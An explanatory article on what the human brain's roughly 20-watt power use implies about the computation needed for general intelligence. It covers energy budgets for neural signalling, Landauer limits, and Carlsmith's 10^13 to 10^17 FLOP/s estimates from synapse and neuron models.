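# The human brain's energy efficiency as evidence about the compute needed for general intelligence

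## The argument and the quantities it uses

The human brain uses about 20 watts of power. It is also the clearest example of general intelligence, the ability to do the whole range of mental work that people typically do. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers therefore treat the brain as evidence about how much computation and energy general intelligence needs. Some conclude that human-level thinking uses only a tiny fraction of the computation that the laws of physics allow on the same power, which would leave machines a great deal of room to exceed the human level. Others reply that the brain is already nearly as efficient as any practical device could be.

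### The argument in steps

The optimistic case runs as follows:

1. The human brain has general intelligence.
2. It runs on about 20 watts.
3. On that power it carries out some number of elementary operations each second.
4. The laws of physics permit far more operations per second on the same power.
5. So human-level cognition needs only a small part of the computation that is physically possible.

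The brain's intelligence and power use are observed, but the number of operations it performs is a shaky estimate. The claim that physics permits far greater energy efficiency depends on that estimate and on what counts as a physical limit.

A shorter argument uses only power consumption. *But won't we run out of data*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that people run on 100 watts, so there is no fundamental obstacle to a general intelligence that needs about as much power as a large light bulb. (The 100 watts are for the whole body; the brain uses 20.) This argument is hard to attack because it doesn't depend on how many operations the brain performs, but it doesn't show how far a machine could outdo a brain.

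### Watts, operations and joules

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 1.7 million joules, or about half a kilowatt-hour, in a day.

An operation is one elementary arithmetic step, such as a multiplication or an addition. Discussions of AI usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), which are arithmetic steps on numbers that a computer stores with a limited number of digits, in a form like scientific notation. FLOP is a count of operations, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. A chip can do more operations with the same energy when it stores numbers at lower precision, meaning with fewer digits.

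Operations per second divided by watts gives operations per joule, the usual measure of energy efficiency in computing. For a brain that does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second:

10^15 operations per second ÷ 20 joules per second = 5 × 10^13 operations per joule

That is fifty trillion operations for each joule.

The 20 watts is measured, but the 10^15 operations per second depends on a decision about what to count. In *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, Merkle (1989) found that neither of the usual units for computers, millions of instructions or millions of floating-point operations per second, seemed quite right for a brain, and suggested counting the operations of synapses, the junctions between neurons. Most estimates now fall between 10^13 and 10^17 operations per second, or 5 × 10^11 to 5 × 10^15 per joule at 20 watts. Some estimates are higher,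 such as the 10^18 given by Advait Madhavan of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quoted in IFLScience's *The human brain runs on 20 watts of power*. Sharma (2026) writes in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* that the question of how much computation a brain does "has no canonical answer", and every figure for the brain's efficiency is therefore uncertain too.

The most commonly cited figure from physics is the Landauer bound, the minimum heat a computer releases when it erases one bit, so that the bit's earlier value can no longer be recovered from the computer's state. At body temperature the bound is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, which allows roughly 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule.

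A brain at 5 × 10^13 operations per joule seems to sit several orders of magnitude below that. The comparison is loose because one FLOP on an ordinary chip involves many bit-level steps, as Sharma notes. The apparent gap also depends heavily on the estimated number of operations. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), which counts operations in a way few people do, assumes about 6 × 10^18 high-precision operations per second, some sixty times the top of the usual range, and calculates that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the Landauer minimum.

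### Enough is not the same as necessary

The human brain works on 20 watts, which shows that 20 watts is enough for general intelligence, though a better design might need only two. Similarly, the number of operations the brain performs is enough, but may not be the minimum. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge needs by studying one that already crosses the river. The builder can count that bridge's bricks or, if it is made of steel, work out how many bricks would do the same job. The builder might find that 100,000 bricks is enough, but still wouldn't know the minimum, having studied one bridge rather than the theory of efficient bridges.

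It is generally easier to show that some amount of compute is sufficient than to show that any less would fail, so brain-based estimates mostly support claims about sufficiency. There may be exceptions. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the project, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. For such tasks, the sufficient amount would be close to the minimum needed. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim.

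Calling a computer "equivalent to the brain" blurs the distinction, because the phrase can mean several things. Carlsmith separates four: the FLOP/s needed to do the same tasks by any method, to do them in a brain-like way, to do them with a system that engineers could realistically find, or some other analogy with human-made computers. The first is the most useful for questions about energy, provided that a brain-equivalent means a computing speed that would be enough to match one human brain, given the right software, and not the minimum speed needed. A convenient round value is 10^15 FLOP/s, though Sharma uses 10^16. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

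### What a working brain proves

The human brain is a physical system that achieves general intelligence on about 20 watts. General intelligence therefore does not inherently require megawatts.

Researchers cannot work out how many FLOP/s the brain's work amounts to from its power draw alone, which would be the same 20 watts whether the right figure were 10^13 or 10^17. Neurons exchange electrical and chemical signals rather than multiplying floating-point numbers, so to get a FLOP/s figure, a researcher has to build a model of the brain (at least on paper), decide which biological details the model can leave out, and count the arithmetic in what remains. The brain's efficiency also does not prove that silicon can match it, because a chip that imitates a synapse with digital arithmetic might need far more energy than the synapse does.

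Besides FLOP/s, the hardware also needs enough memory and fast enough connections to move data around, or the arithmetic units sit idle. Carlsmith assumes that these other resources are adequate, and warns that his figures therefore cannot be used to tell which actual computers could match a person.

A computer also needs the right software, which here includes trained AI models as well as hand-written programs. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet Carlsmith reports that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of contexts. A laptop can easily run 302 simple model neurons, so a lack of computing power can hardly be the only obstacle. Researchers don't know enough about what the simulation should compute. This gap in knowledge is far larger for the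 human brain, though AI developers may be able to avoid it by training a system that works differently.

### Running a system and producing it

Running compute is the number of operations per second that a finished system uses while it works. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce it. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times as much, according to figures that Carlsmith cites. So a machine fast enough to run a human-level system may exist well before anyone can afford to train such a system. In the shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), Carlsmith treats this as a main reason not to read brain estimates as forecasts of AI.

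The brain's 20 watts is the power it draws while running, not the total energy it uses as it learns. The introduction to *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this figure with the megawatt-hours that large training runs consume. But over thirty years, including the years it spends learning, a 20-watt brain uses a little over five megawatt-hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar point when he said "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human", which Afifi-Sabet (2026) presents in *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* as a defence of the energy used in AI training. Altman is right that the comparison should include training on both sides. AI training still uses far more energy, since a single leading run now draws about as much power as a small city for weeks at a time, according to Sharma.

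Lifetime learning can also be measured in operations. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates it at 10^24 FLOP, which is the total for a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s for about 32 years. Neither this figure nor the five megawatt-hours includes the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that produced the structure of a newborn's brain. Whether that evolution should count as training depends partly on the purpose of the comparison.

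### Limits of physics and limits of engineering

"Physically possible" can mean that no law of nature forbids something, or that somebody could actually build it. The Landauer bound is a limit set by the laws of nature, but it does not apply to every computer. It constrains conventional computers, including today's chips, which discard information and signal energy at each step. Reversible computers avoid erasing information, so they are not subject to the bound at each step, but whether reversible computing will ever be practical is an open question.

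Engineering limits are tighter than the Landauer bound because real devices have to switch reliably despite heat and noise, and move signals along real wires. Forethought estimates that AI chips could perform about 200 times more operations per joule within the current chip technology, and could improve by more than six orders of magnitude before reaching the Landauer bound. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* describes limits on the Landauer scale as "conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware", and they seem to be of limited use to chip designers.

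Much of the disagreement about the brain comes from the same ambiguity. Yudkowsky has written that the brain computes about half a million times less efficiently than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. Jacob Cannell quotes this in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* and objects that a synapse performs an analogue multiplication, and that the minimum energy for that step is orders of magnitude higher than Yudkowsky supposes. A brain could be very far from the Landauer bound and still be close to the best that anyone can build.

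### Why the answer matters

In his 2022 essay *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell reasons that if the brain falls about six orders of magnitude short of the practical limits of efficiency, computer hardware should keep improving by about that much after it matches the brain. He estimates this would take perhaps two decades at current rates, or much less if AI systems speed up the work. If the brain is already near those limits, as Cannell believes, hardware can improve little after matching it. Forethought argues more generally that the closer the limits are, the smaller the possible gains in capability.

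More efficient hardware is only one way to increase the computing available to AI. Forethought estimates, in a research note it describes as rough, that better software could add the equivalent of twelve orders of magnitude of computing, and that making more chips could add five using energy captured on Earth. A data centre is also not limited to the brain's size or its 20 watts. Even if no machine could ever be more energy-efficient than the brain, a developer could still build one that uses a thousand or a million times the power. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, says "absolutely not" when asked whether human intelligence is the upper limit of what is possible, in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). He could still be right if the brain is near the practical limit of energy efficiency, but greater-than-human intelligence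 would then need more electricity and would probably take longer to arrive.

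## Where the brain's 20 watts go

The 20-watt figure measures the fuel the brain takes in. Most of that energy keeps cells alive and ready to fire, or carries signals between them. Researchers disagree about how much of the rest counts as computation.

### Measuring the total

The brain runs almost entirely on glucose, which it burns with oxygen from the blood. Physiologists can measure the brain's total glucose use by multiplying the difference in glucose between the blood entering and leaving it by the rate of blood flow. Positron emission tomography (PET), a scan that follows a radioactive tracer, gives estimates for separate regions. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) uses a median of 77 milligrams of glucose a minute for a young adult's whole brain. Burning that much releases about 1,200 joules a minute, or 20 watts. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight and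 uses about 20% of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How much energy does it take to think* (2025).

Neurons run mainly on adenosine triphosphate (ATP), a molecule that carries energy to wherever the cell needs it. Cells make ATP with energy from glucose, losing more than half of that energy as heat. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) estimates that the whole brain gets 9.6 watts of usable power from ATP, about half of the 20 watts supplied by its fuel, and that the cortex, the folded outer layer, gets 4.4 watts, assuming 32 ATP molecules per glucose molecule and 6.4 × 10^-20 joules per ATP. A newer preprint, *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* (2026), assigns 3.09 watts of ATP power to the cortex's grey matter, which holds the neurons and most of their synapses, and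 1.85 watts to white matter, the long-distance wiring.

Hard thinking barely changes the brain's total energy use. *The restless brain* reports that changes in brain activity often raise energy use by less than 5% of the baseline, an observation it traces to Louis Sokoloff, Seymour Kety and their colleagues more than fifty years earlier. *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* (2020) puts the local increase during intense focus at less than 10%, and reports reductions of 10 to 30% in sleep and 50% in a coma.

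*The restless brain* cites estimates that 60 to 80% of the brain's energy supports signalling between neurons, though it advises caution about them. Much of that signalling continues whether or not the person is doing a task, so we can't conclude that thinking uses a watt or less and that the other nineteen are overhead.

### What one spike costs

A resting neuron keeps the concentration of sodium ions inside it low and that of potassium ions high. When it fires, channels in its membrane open, sodium rushes in, and potassium then flows out. This pulse, called a spike, travels along the axon, the neuron's output fibre. At a synapse, calcium enters the end of the axon and triggers the release of a small packet of transmitter, usually glutamate. The glutamate opens channels that let sodium into the receiving neuron.

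The ions in all these currents move from high to low concentration (or towards the opposite charge), which needs no ATP. Moving them back does. A pump in the membrane uses one ATP molecule to push three sodium ions out and bring two potassium ions in, and it repeats this until it has restored the original concentrations. Supporting cells called astrocytes also use ATP to collect the glutamate and recycle it.

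Lennie estimates that one spike in the human cortex uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, or about 1.5 × 10^-10 joules. He assumes that the average neuron has 17,500 synapses and that half of them fail to release transmitter on each spike. Undoing the currents in the receiving neurons takes 52% of the energy, and sending the spike along the axon takes 33%. Transmitter release and recycling together take 9%, and nearly all the rest goes to spreading the spike through the dendrites, the neuron's input branches.

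These numbers imply about 160,000 ATP molecules for each synaptic event that releases transmitter, and *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* gives the same count. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives 10^-14 joules per synaptic transmission, while *Physics for Neuromorphic Computing* gives 2.6 × 10^-14, apparently because it counts all the glucose energy used to make each ATP molecule.

### Two ways to draw up a budget

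*An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001) is the standard estimate, calculated for rodents. Attwell and Laughlin used anatomical and physiological data to work out how many ions cross the membrane in each process, converted that number into the ATP needed to pump the ions back, and multiplied by how often the process happens. They estimated that spikes use 47% of the energy for signalling, the effects of glutamate on receiving neurons 34%, resting potentials (the voltage a neuron maintains between spikes) 13%, and glutamate recycling 3%.

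The result depends heavily on how often neurons fire. Attwell and Laughlin assumed an average of 4 spikes per second, according to the review *Synapses*. They calculated that one more spike per neuron per second would raise oxygen use by 145 millilitres per hour per 100 grams of grey matter.

Early estimates of the energy used by spikes were too high because they were extrapolated from the giant axon of the squid. In that axon, sodium is still entering when potassium starts to leave, so the two currents partly cancel and the pump has to move more ions. Mammalian neurons separate the two currents better. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell redid the budget in 2012 and cut the share for spikes to 21%, with 50% for glutamate's effects on receiving neurons and 20% for resting potentials. According to *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, the early budgets probably also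 underestimated how often synapses release transmitter.

*Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review from December 2025, reports that sodium entry during a spike is only 25% above the theoretical minimum. It adds that existing budgets may understate the energy used to recycle the packets that hold transmitter. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, a 2026 review, attributes 80% of the brain's energy use to synapses.

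Lennie worked in the opposite direction, from the energy supply of the human cortex to the number of spikes it can support:

1. The cortex uses 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules a minute.
2. Drugs that block the sodium-potassium pump cut consumption by about half, so the pump uses about 1.7 × 10^21.
3. Resting potentials in neurons and astrocytes take 1.3 × 10^21 of that.
4. The remaining 3.9 × 10^20 or so, shared among 19 billion neurons at 2.2 billion ATP of pumping per spike, supports an average of 0.16 spikes per second.

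The brain's energy supply limits cortical neurons to an average of about one spike every six seconds. If a strong signal means 10 spikes in a fifth of a second, only about one cortical neuron in 312 can be sending one at any moment. An average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

The rate of 0.16 comes from subtracting one large, uncertain number from another, so it changes a lot when the inputs change. In Lennie's error analysis, it falls to 0.02 if the pump uses 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, and rises to 0.30 if the pump uses 60%. It reaches 0.94 when he chooses several assumptions that lower the energy per spike and raise the energy available.

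Estimates also disagree about how much of the cortex's energy goes to upkeep rather than signalling. In Lennie's budget, only about 15% goes to spikes and their consequences. Hyder, Rothman and Bennett (2013) estimated the signalling and nonsignalling shares separately in *Cortical energy demands of signaling and nonsignaling components in brain are conserved*. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* summarises their result as signalling using about four times as much energy as everything else, or 80% of the total. Using 80% instead of 15% in Lennie's calculation gives an average firing rate of about one spike per second per neuron. An average between 0.16 and 1 seems reasonable. The rate matters because the usual estimates of the brain's operations per second multiply a firing rate by a number of synapses.

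### Computation and communication

The budgets above divide energy by cellular process, but Levy and Calvert (2021) divide it between communication and computation in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*.

Vocal's *Brain power*, a repost of a commentary on the paper, explains how the paper defines communication and computation. Communication moves information from place to place without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, while computation transforms inputs into an output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as estimating some hidden quantity from its inputs and encoding the estimate in the time between one spike and the next. The energy used for computation is then the ATP needed to undo the excitatory currents that build up before each spike. The energy used for communication includes what goes to spikes, the resting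 potentials of axons and the recycling of transmitter packets. Levy and Calvert also estimate that 27% of the cortex's power goes to processes associated with growing synapses.

The 35-to-1 ratio of communication to computation is much less reliable than it looks. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), put computation at 0.2 watts of ATP and communication at over 20 times as much. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) had used a narrower definition of computation, under which communication took 99.998% of the energy, about 50,000 times as much as computation.

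Definitions also explain only part of the difference between the two budgets. Howarth and colleagues attribute half of all signalling energy to glutamate's effects on receiving neurons, which are largely the excitatory currents that Levy and Calvert count as computation. On the rodent figures, computation would therefore use about as much energy as the rest of signalling. The two budgets must also use different estimates of how large these currents are or how often they flow.

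Levy and Calvert defend their definition partly by showing that, given certain constraints, neurons are optimal under it. This is a legitimate way to look for the purpose of a neuron's design, but citing the result as independent evidence that the brain computes efficiently would be circular.

### The energy cost of a bit

Another approach measures how much information neurons transmit, which avoids having to decide what they compute. The best-known estimate is by Laughlin, de Ruyter van Steveninck and Anderson (1998), who studied the blowfly's eye. *Cytoskeletal Signaling*, a later paper on memory, gives the usual figures of about 10^4 ATP molecules to transmit one bit at a chemical synapse and 10^6 to 10^7 for spikes or for signals that vary smoothly in voltage.

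These papers use values of 6 to 9 × 10^-20 joules per ATP, which means a bit at a synapse takes somewhat less than 10^-15 joules. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) gives the equivalent of about 4 × 10^-16 joules. A bit sent by spikes takes roughly 10^-13 to 10^-12 joules. Even at a synapse, a bit takes more than 100,000 times the Landauer bound.

The energy a cell uses per bit includes the energy it needs for upkeep. *Fly Photoreceptors Demonstrate Energy-Information Trade-Offs in Neural Coding* divided the total energy use of four types of fly light receptor by the information each transmitted at different light levels. A receptor uses energy even in darkness, and in dim light this fixed amount is spread over very few bits. As the light grew brighter, the energy per bit fell by a factor of about 3 in one species and about 10 in two others. The measured efficiency of a single cell can therefore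 vary about tenfold depending on how much information it is transmitting.

### Precision costs energy

If the brain's energy supply shapes how it processes information, a food shortage should change that processing. Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues tested this in *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (2022) by restricting the food of mice and recording from neurons in the visual cortex. Excitatory currents at synapses weakened, which cut synaptic ATP use by 29%. The neurons still fired at about the normal rate because changes in their membranes made them easier to excite.

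With this saving, the neurons' responses to images became more variable, and their tuning to the angle of a line became 32% broader, so a typical neuron responded to a wider range of angles. The mice also became worse at fine visual discrimination. A follow-up, *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, notes that the original mice were male and that the response to food restriction differs by sex.

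The experiment is good evidence that part of the cortex's energy is used for precision. It doesn't show whether the normal setting is the most efficient one, but experiments on synapses along the visual pathway offer some evidence. Researchers strengthened and weakened the currents at these synapses and measured how much information got across. Stronger currents always carried more bits per second, but *Efficient coding predicts synaptic conductance* (2026) reports that bits per joule peaked at the natural strength. These synapses seem to have evolved to save energy, with some loss of speed and accuracy.

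### Which watts to count

Take the round figure of 10^15 operations per second. Its energy efficiency varies by a factor of about 200 depending on which watts go into the division:

| Energy counted | Watts | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| All the glucose the brain burns | 20 | 5 × 10^13 |
| All the brain's usable ATP | 9.6 | 1 × 10^14 |
| Cortical computation, Levy and Calvert's 2020 estimate | 0.2 | 5 × 10^15 |
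| Cortical computation at a ratio of 35 | about 0.1 | about 10^16 |

The last row is based on the 4.94 watts of cortical ATP in the 2026 preprint, with 27% subtracted for growing synapses and the remainder split 35 to 1. Both cortical rows slightly overstate the brain's efficiency because they attribute all of the brain's operations to the cortex.

Dividing the brain's synaptic operations per second by all 20 watts counts the energy that keeps cells alive as energy used for computation. Olin-Ammentorp does this deliberately in *More than MACs* (2025) and gets 3.5 to 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. In a related estimate of the energy per spoken word, he argues that the brain's other processes are not "optional" and belong in the total. He is right when the comparison is between a brain and a whole computer, because a chip's power rating also covers much more than arithmetic. *Dendritic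 nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (2026) cites 2 × 10^-14 joules for adding two 32-bit numbers and about 64,000 times as much for fetching them from memory. A comparison that includes only the energy the brain uses for computing should therefore include only the energy the chip uses for arithmetic.

The small denominators help measure how close the brain's elementary steps come to physical limits. They don't show that a machine could think on 0.2 watts. An artificial device doesn't need to replace proteins or grow membranes, so it could avoid some of the brain's upkeep. But it would still have to move signals between its parts, which alone takes more than 4 watts in the cortex, according to Levy and Calvert's 2020 figures.

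## Counting operations from synapses and neurons

The number of operations the brain performs each second is much less certain than its power use. Carlsmith's 2020 estimate runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a factor of 10,000, and he warns that the calculations behind it are back-of-the-envelope.

A neuron influences the rest of the brain through the signals it sends, so his model of the brain can summarise or leave out any process inside a neuron that doesn't change those signals. The cost then has three parts:

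Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other kinds of signal

Standard signalling covers what happens when a spike reaches a synapse and what determines when each neuron fires. Carlsmith, whose training is in philosophy, consulted more than thirty experts about how much compute these processes require. He thinks the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower estimates than the field as a whole.

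### Spikes arriving at synapses

Carlsmith multiplies three quantities:

- **Synapses:** 10^14 to 10^15, from about 10^11 neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each
- **Spikes arriving at each synapse:** 0.1 to 1 per second
- **Cost of each synaptic event:** 1 to 100 FLOP

The low end is 10^14 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^13 FLOP/s, and the high end is 10^15 × 1 × 100 = 10^17 FLOP/s. Multiplying the logarithmic midpoints of the three ranges gives 10^15 FLOP/s, the usual round figure for compute equivalent to a brain.

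Synapses are hard to count because they start to decay soon after death and, at only 200 to 500 nanometres across, are visible only under an electron microscope. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that surprisingly little is known about how many synapses neurons have in different parts of the human brain.

Much of the disagreement among older estimates comes from the firing rates they assume. Nick Bostrom's 1998 calculation assumed 100 spikes per second and reached 10^17 operations per second. Merkle assumed 10 and reached 10^16, and Max Tegmark, in 2017, assumed about one and reached 10^15. Carlsmith prefers low rates mainly because of Lennie's energy budget, which allows cortical neurons an average of less than one spike per second. Recordings may also overstate the average, since electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. One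 estimate is that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex are nearly silent. Still, some of the experts used averages as high as 10, which would raise the top of the range to 10^18.

The low estimate of one FLOP per event assumes that a spike raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, the synaptic weight. Because a spike either happens or doesn't, a computer can add the weight without multiplying. The addition can also be low-precision. Estimates of the information stored in a synapse run from a quarter of a bit to about five bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be precise enough, compared with 32 bits for a standard FLOP.

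The high estimate of 100 FLOP allows for details that a single addition misses. The channels at a synapse take time to open and close, so the current builds up and fades, which can affect when the receiving neuron fires. Sarpeshkar (2010) counts 40 FLOP for this. The rest is a margin for other complications, such as the randomness with which synapses release transmitter. A computer can probably imitate this randomness with little computation by drawing random numbers, and most network models leave it out.

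### Deciding when to fire

Firing decisions can add substantially to the operation count, even though the brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses. A typical model recalculates each neuron's voltage a thousand or more times a second, while a synapse receives a spike about once a second or less, so the total number of voltage updates across the brain is roughly equal to the number of spikes that synapses receive.

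The cost therefore depends on how complicated the model of each neuron is. Carlsmith gives five examples:

| Model of one neuron | FLOP | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich model | 13 every millisecond | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 every 0.1 milliseconds | about 10^17 |
| Beniaguev deep network | about 10^7 every millisecond | about 10^21 |
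| Hay detailed model | perhaps 10^10 every millisecond | perhaps 10^24 |

The simple threshold unit is a standard component of artificial neural networks. It adds up its inputs and outputs the total if it is above zero, or zero otherwise. It does not model spikes or other biological details.

The Izhikevich model describes a spiking neuron with two equations. It can reproduce many firing patterns of real cells, such as firing that slows down as a stimulus continues. Simpler spiking models need nearly as much computation but can't reproduce this range of patterns. Izhikevich argues that a change of variables would turn a family of more detailed models into his.

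The Hodgkin-Huxley model uses differential equations to describe the flow of ions through the channels in a neuron's membrane. The version in the table has a single compartment, meaning that it treats the voltage as the same everywhere in the cell and ignores the cell's shape.

The last two rows describe a large pyramidal neuron from layer 5 of the cortex. Hay and colleagues (2011) modeled the cell and its branching dendrites as many compartments, each with its own voltage. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained a seven-layer artificial neural network to predict that model's output. The network ran about 2,000 times faster than the Hay model, so Carlsmith multiplied the network's compute by about a thousand to get his very loose figure for the Hay model.

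He uses 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for firing decisions and thinks even the Hodgkin-Huxley model is more than the brain's tasks require, partly because simpler models predict spikes fairly well. Brette and Gerstner (2005) found that a simple model predicted 96% of a more detailed model's spikes to within two milliseconds. Naud and Gerstner reported in a 2012 review that simple models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes in real pyramidal neurons.

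These results are less reassuring than they look. In many of the tests, researchers injected current directly into the cell body of a neuron in a dish, bypassing the dendrites. Nobody knows how accurate the predictions need to be, either. Carlsmith points out that someone could predict the volume and turn-taking of a conversation without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

### Learning and the brain's other signals

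People can learn new tasks, so a budget for everything the brain can do has to include learning. Neuroscientists have no agreed model of how the brain learns, but the candidates give some idea of the cost:

- Hebbian rules, which strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update.
- Gradient descent, the usual way to train AI models, roughly doubles the cost of running a network, because it adds a backward pass about as expensive as the forward one.
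- Benna and Fusi (2016) give each synapse several variables that change at different speeds, which helps to stop new memories from overwriting old ones. This might multiply the cost by anything from 2 to 30.

Carlsmith concludes that 100 FLOP per synaptic event would probably cover learning, and that less than one FLOP might be enough. Some of the brain changes involved in learning are very slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines (the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit) appear or disappear in two weeks. But he counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the estimate. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists he interviewed, suggested that the brain may also be adjusting its ion channels, which greatly outnumber its synapses.

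Neurons also communicate without ordinary synapses. Some of these signals clearly affect behaviour, but even important signals can take little arithmetic to model. For instance, neurons release molecules called neuropeptides into the space between cells. Releasing one packet may take about 400 spikes, and the molecules then drift slowly to whole groups of cells, so a model could represent them with relatively few numbers that seldom change.

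Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, support neurons but can also influence behaviour. In zebrafish, astrocytes (a type of glia) accumulate evidence that the fish's actions aren't working, then trigger a change in behaviour. The human brain has about as many glia as neurons. Carlsmith estimates that if each took as much computation to model as a neuron, including them would probably less than double the total compute estimate. Glia also use only about 3% as much energy per cell as neurons, on one estimate, so they are unlikely to do most of the brain's information processing.

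Gap junctions are harder to dismiss. These channels let electrical signals pass directly between two cells without a spike. If a model had to update them every millisecond, they would need less compute than ordinary synapses only if they were about a thousand times rarer. Carlsmith doubts they add much, but mostly because experts treat their role as minor.

More recent work hasn't settled these questions. Zanichelli and colleagues report that most brain models still leave out neuromodulation, the chemical adjustment of whole groups of neurons, and that researchers don't know how much neuropeptides contribute to the brain's information processing. Mutant worms that lack particular neuropeptides have many behavioural defects, which is good evidence that these signals matter but little help in estimating how many FLOP/s they would add.

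### Paying by the spike or by the millisecond

The 10^13 to 10^17 range assumes that a synapse costs nothing until a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of one millisecond, and only one FLOP per update, the cost is:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 1,000 updates per second × 1 FLOP = 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s

This budget starts where the other one ends. At 100 FLOP per update it would reach 10^20.

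Counting a synapse's operations only when a spike arrives is reasonable if nothing important happens there between spikes. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) successfully ran a simulation of the cortex this way, updating neurons at every time step but synapses only when spikes arrived. This way of counting would be a mistake if learning depends on chemical changes that continue between spikes and need frequent updates.

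Even a millisecond may be too coarse for some circuits. Neurons in an owl's auditory system can detect timing differences of less than ten microseconds. Carlsmith suggests such cases may be too rare to affect the total much, but the estimate would rise a great deal if the whole brain needed this precision.

The same choice could also make the estimate too high. His figures for firing decisions count operations for each neuron at every time step, though most neurons rarely fire. Paul Christiano suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and work out all its spikes for that period at once.

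### What dendrites add

Simple models treat dendrites as wires that carry inputs to the cell body. Real dendrites can produce spikes of their own and combine inputs in ways other than simple addition. In one set of recordings from living animals, dendrites spiked five to ten times as often as cell bodies.

Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser on the project and now chief executive of Anthropic, argued that the branching shape of dendrites limits how much computation they can add. Carlsmith illustrates this with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. Adding the inputs takes 1,000 FLOP, and a nonlinear step, in which the output is not proportional to the input, takes another 10.

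Now suppose the neuron has ten dendritic branches. Each adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear step, and the cell body then combines the ten results:

10 × (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1,120 FLOP

These nonlinear steps let the neuron perform more complex operations with only 11% more computation. Because the branches join like those of a tree, a neuron can't have more of these steps than inputs, so with the same computation per step and per input, the total can rise at most about elevenfold.

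The weakness of this argument is that it counts operations for every input at every time step. A neuron with 1,000 synapses receives about one spike per millisecond, so a model that computes only when spikes arrive usually needs only one addition in that time. Recalculating 100 dendritic branches every millisecond could then easily multiply the number of operations by 100. Carlsmith acknowledges this, but notes that many models of dendrites use fewer branches and that the branches may not need updating every millisecond.

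The Beniaguev network is the best evidence he found that dendrites might require a lot of computation. It needs roughly 10 million multiply-and-add steps to predict one millisecond of the neuron's behaviour, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron and 2 × 10^21 for the whole brain. Most of the difficulty comes from NMDA receptors, a type of glutamate receptor whose effects last a long time and depend on the dendrite's voltage. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the currents through these receptors, a much smaller network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

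The compute used by the network is still an upper limit on what is needed to predict the cell. Beniaguev and colleagues think a smaller network may be able to make the same predictions, and the brain's tasks may not require predicting exact voltages and the timing of individual spikes, as their network does. The network's size also doesn't show that a neuron can do everything the network can, just as needing a supercomputer to predict a hurricane wouldn't show that the hurricane could do the supercomputer's work.

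Beniaguev and colleagues suggested a good test, which is to try to teach a real layer 5 neuron a task that such networks can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the higher estimates. Christiano is very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

### Copying a neuron or doing its job

A perfect model of every neuron might still use far more computation than the brain's tasks require. Carlsmith illustrates this by applying his method to a computer chip. Nvidia's V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles per second. An investigator who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle, which gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip can do about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high.

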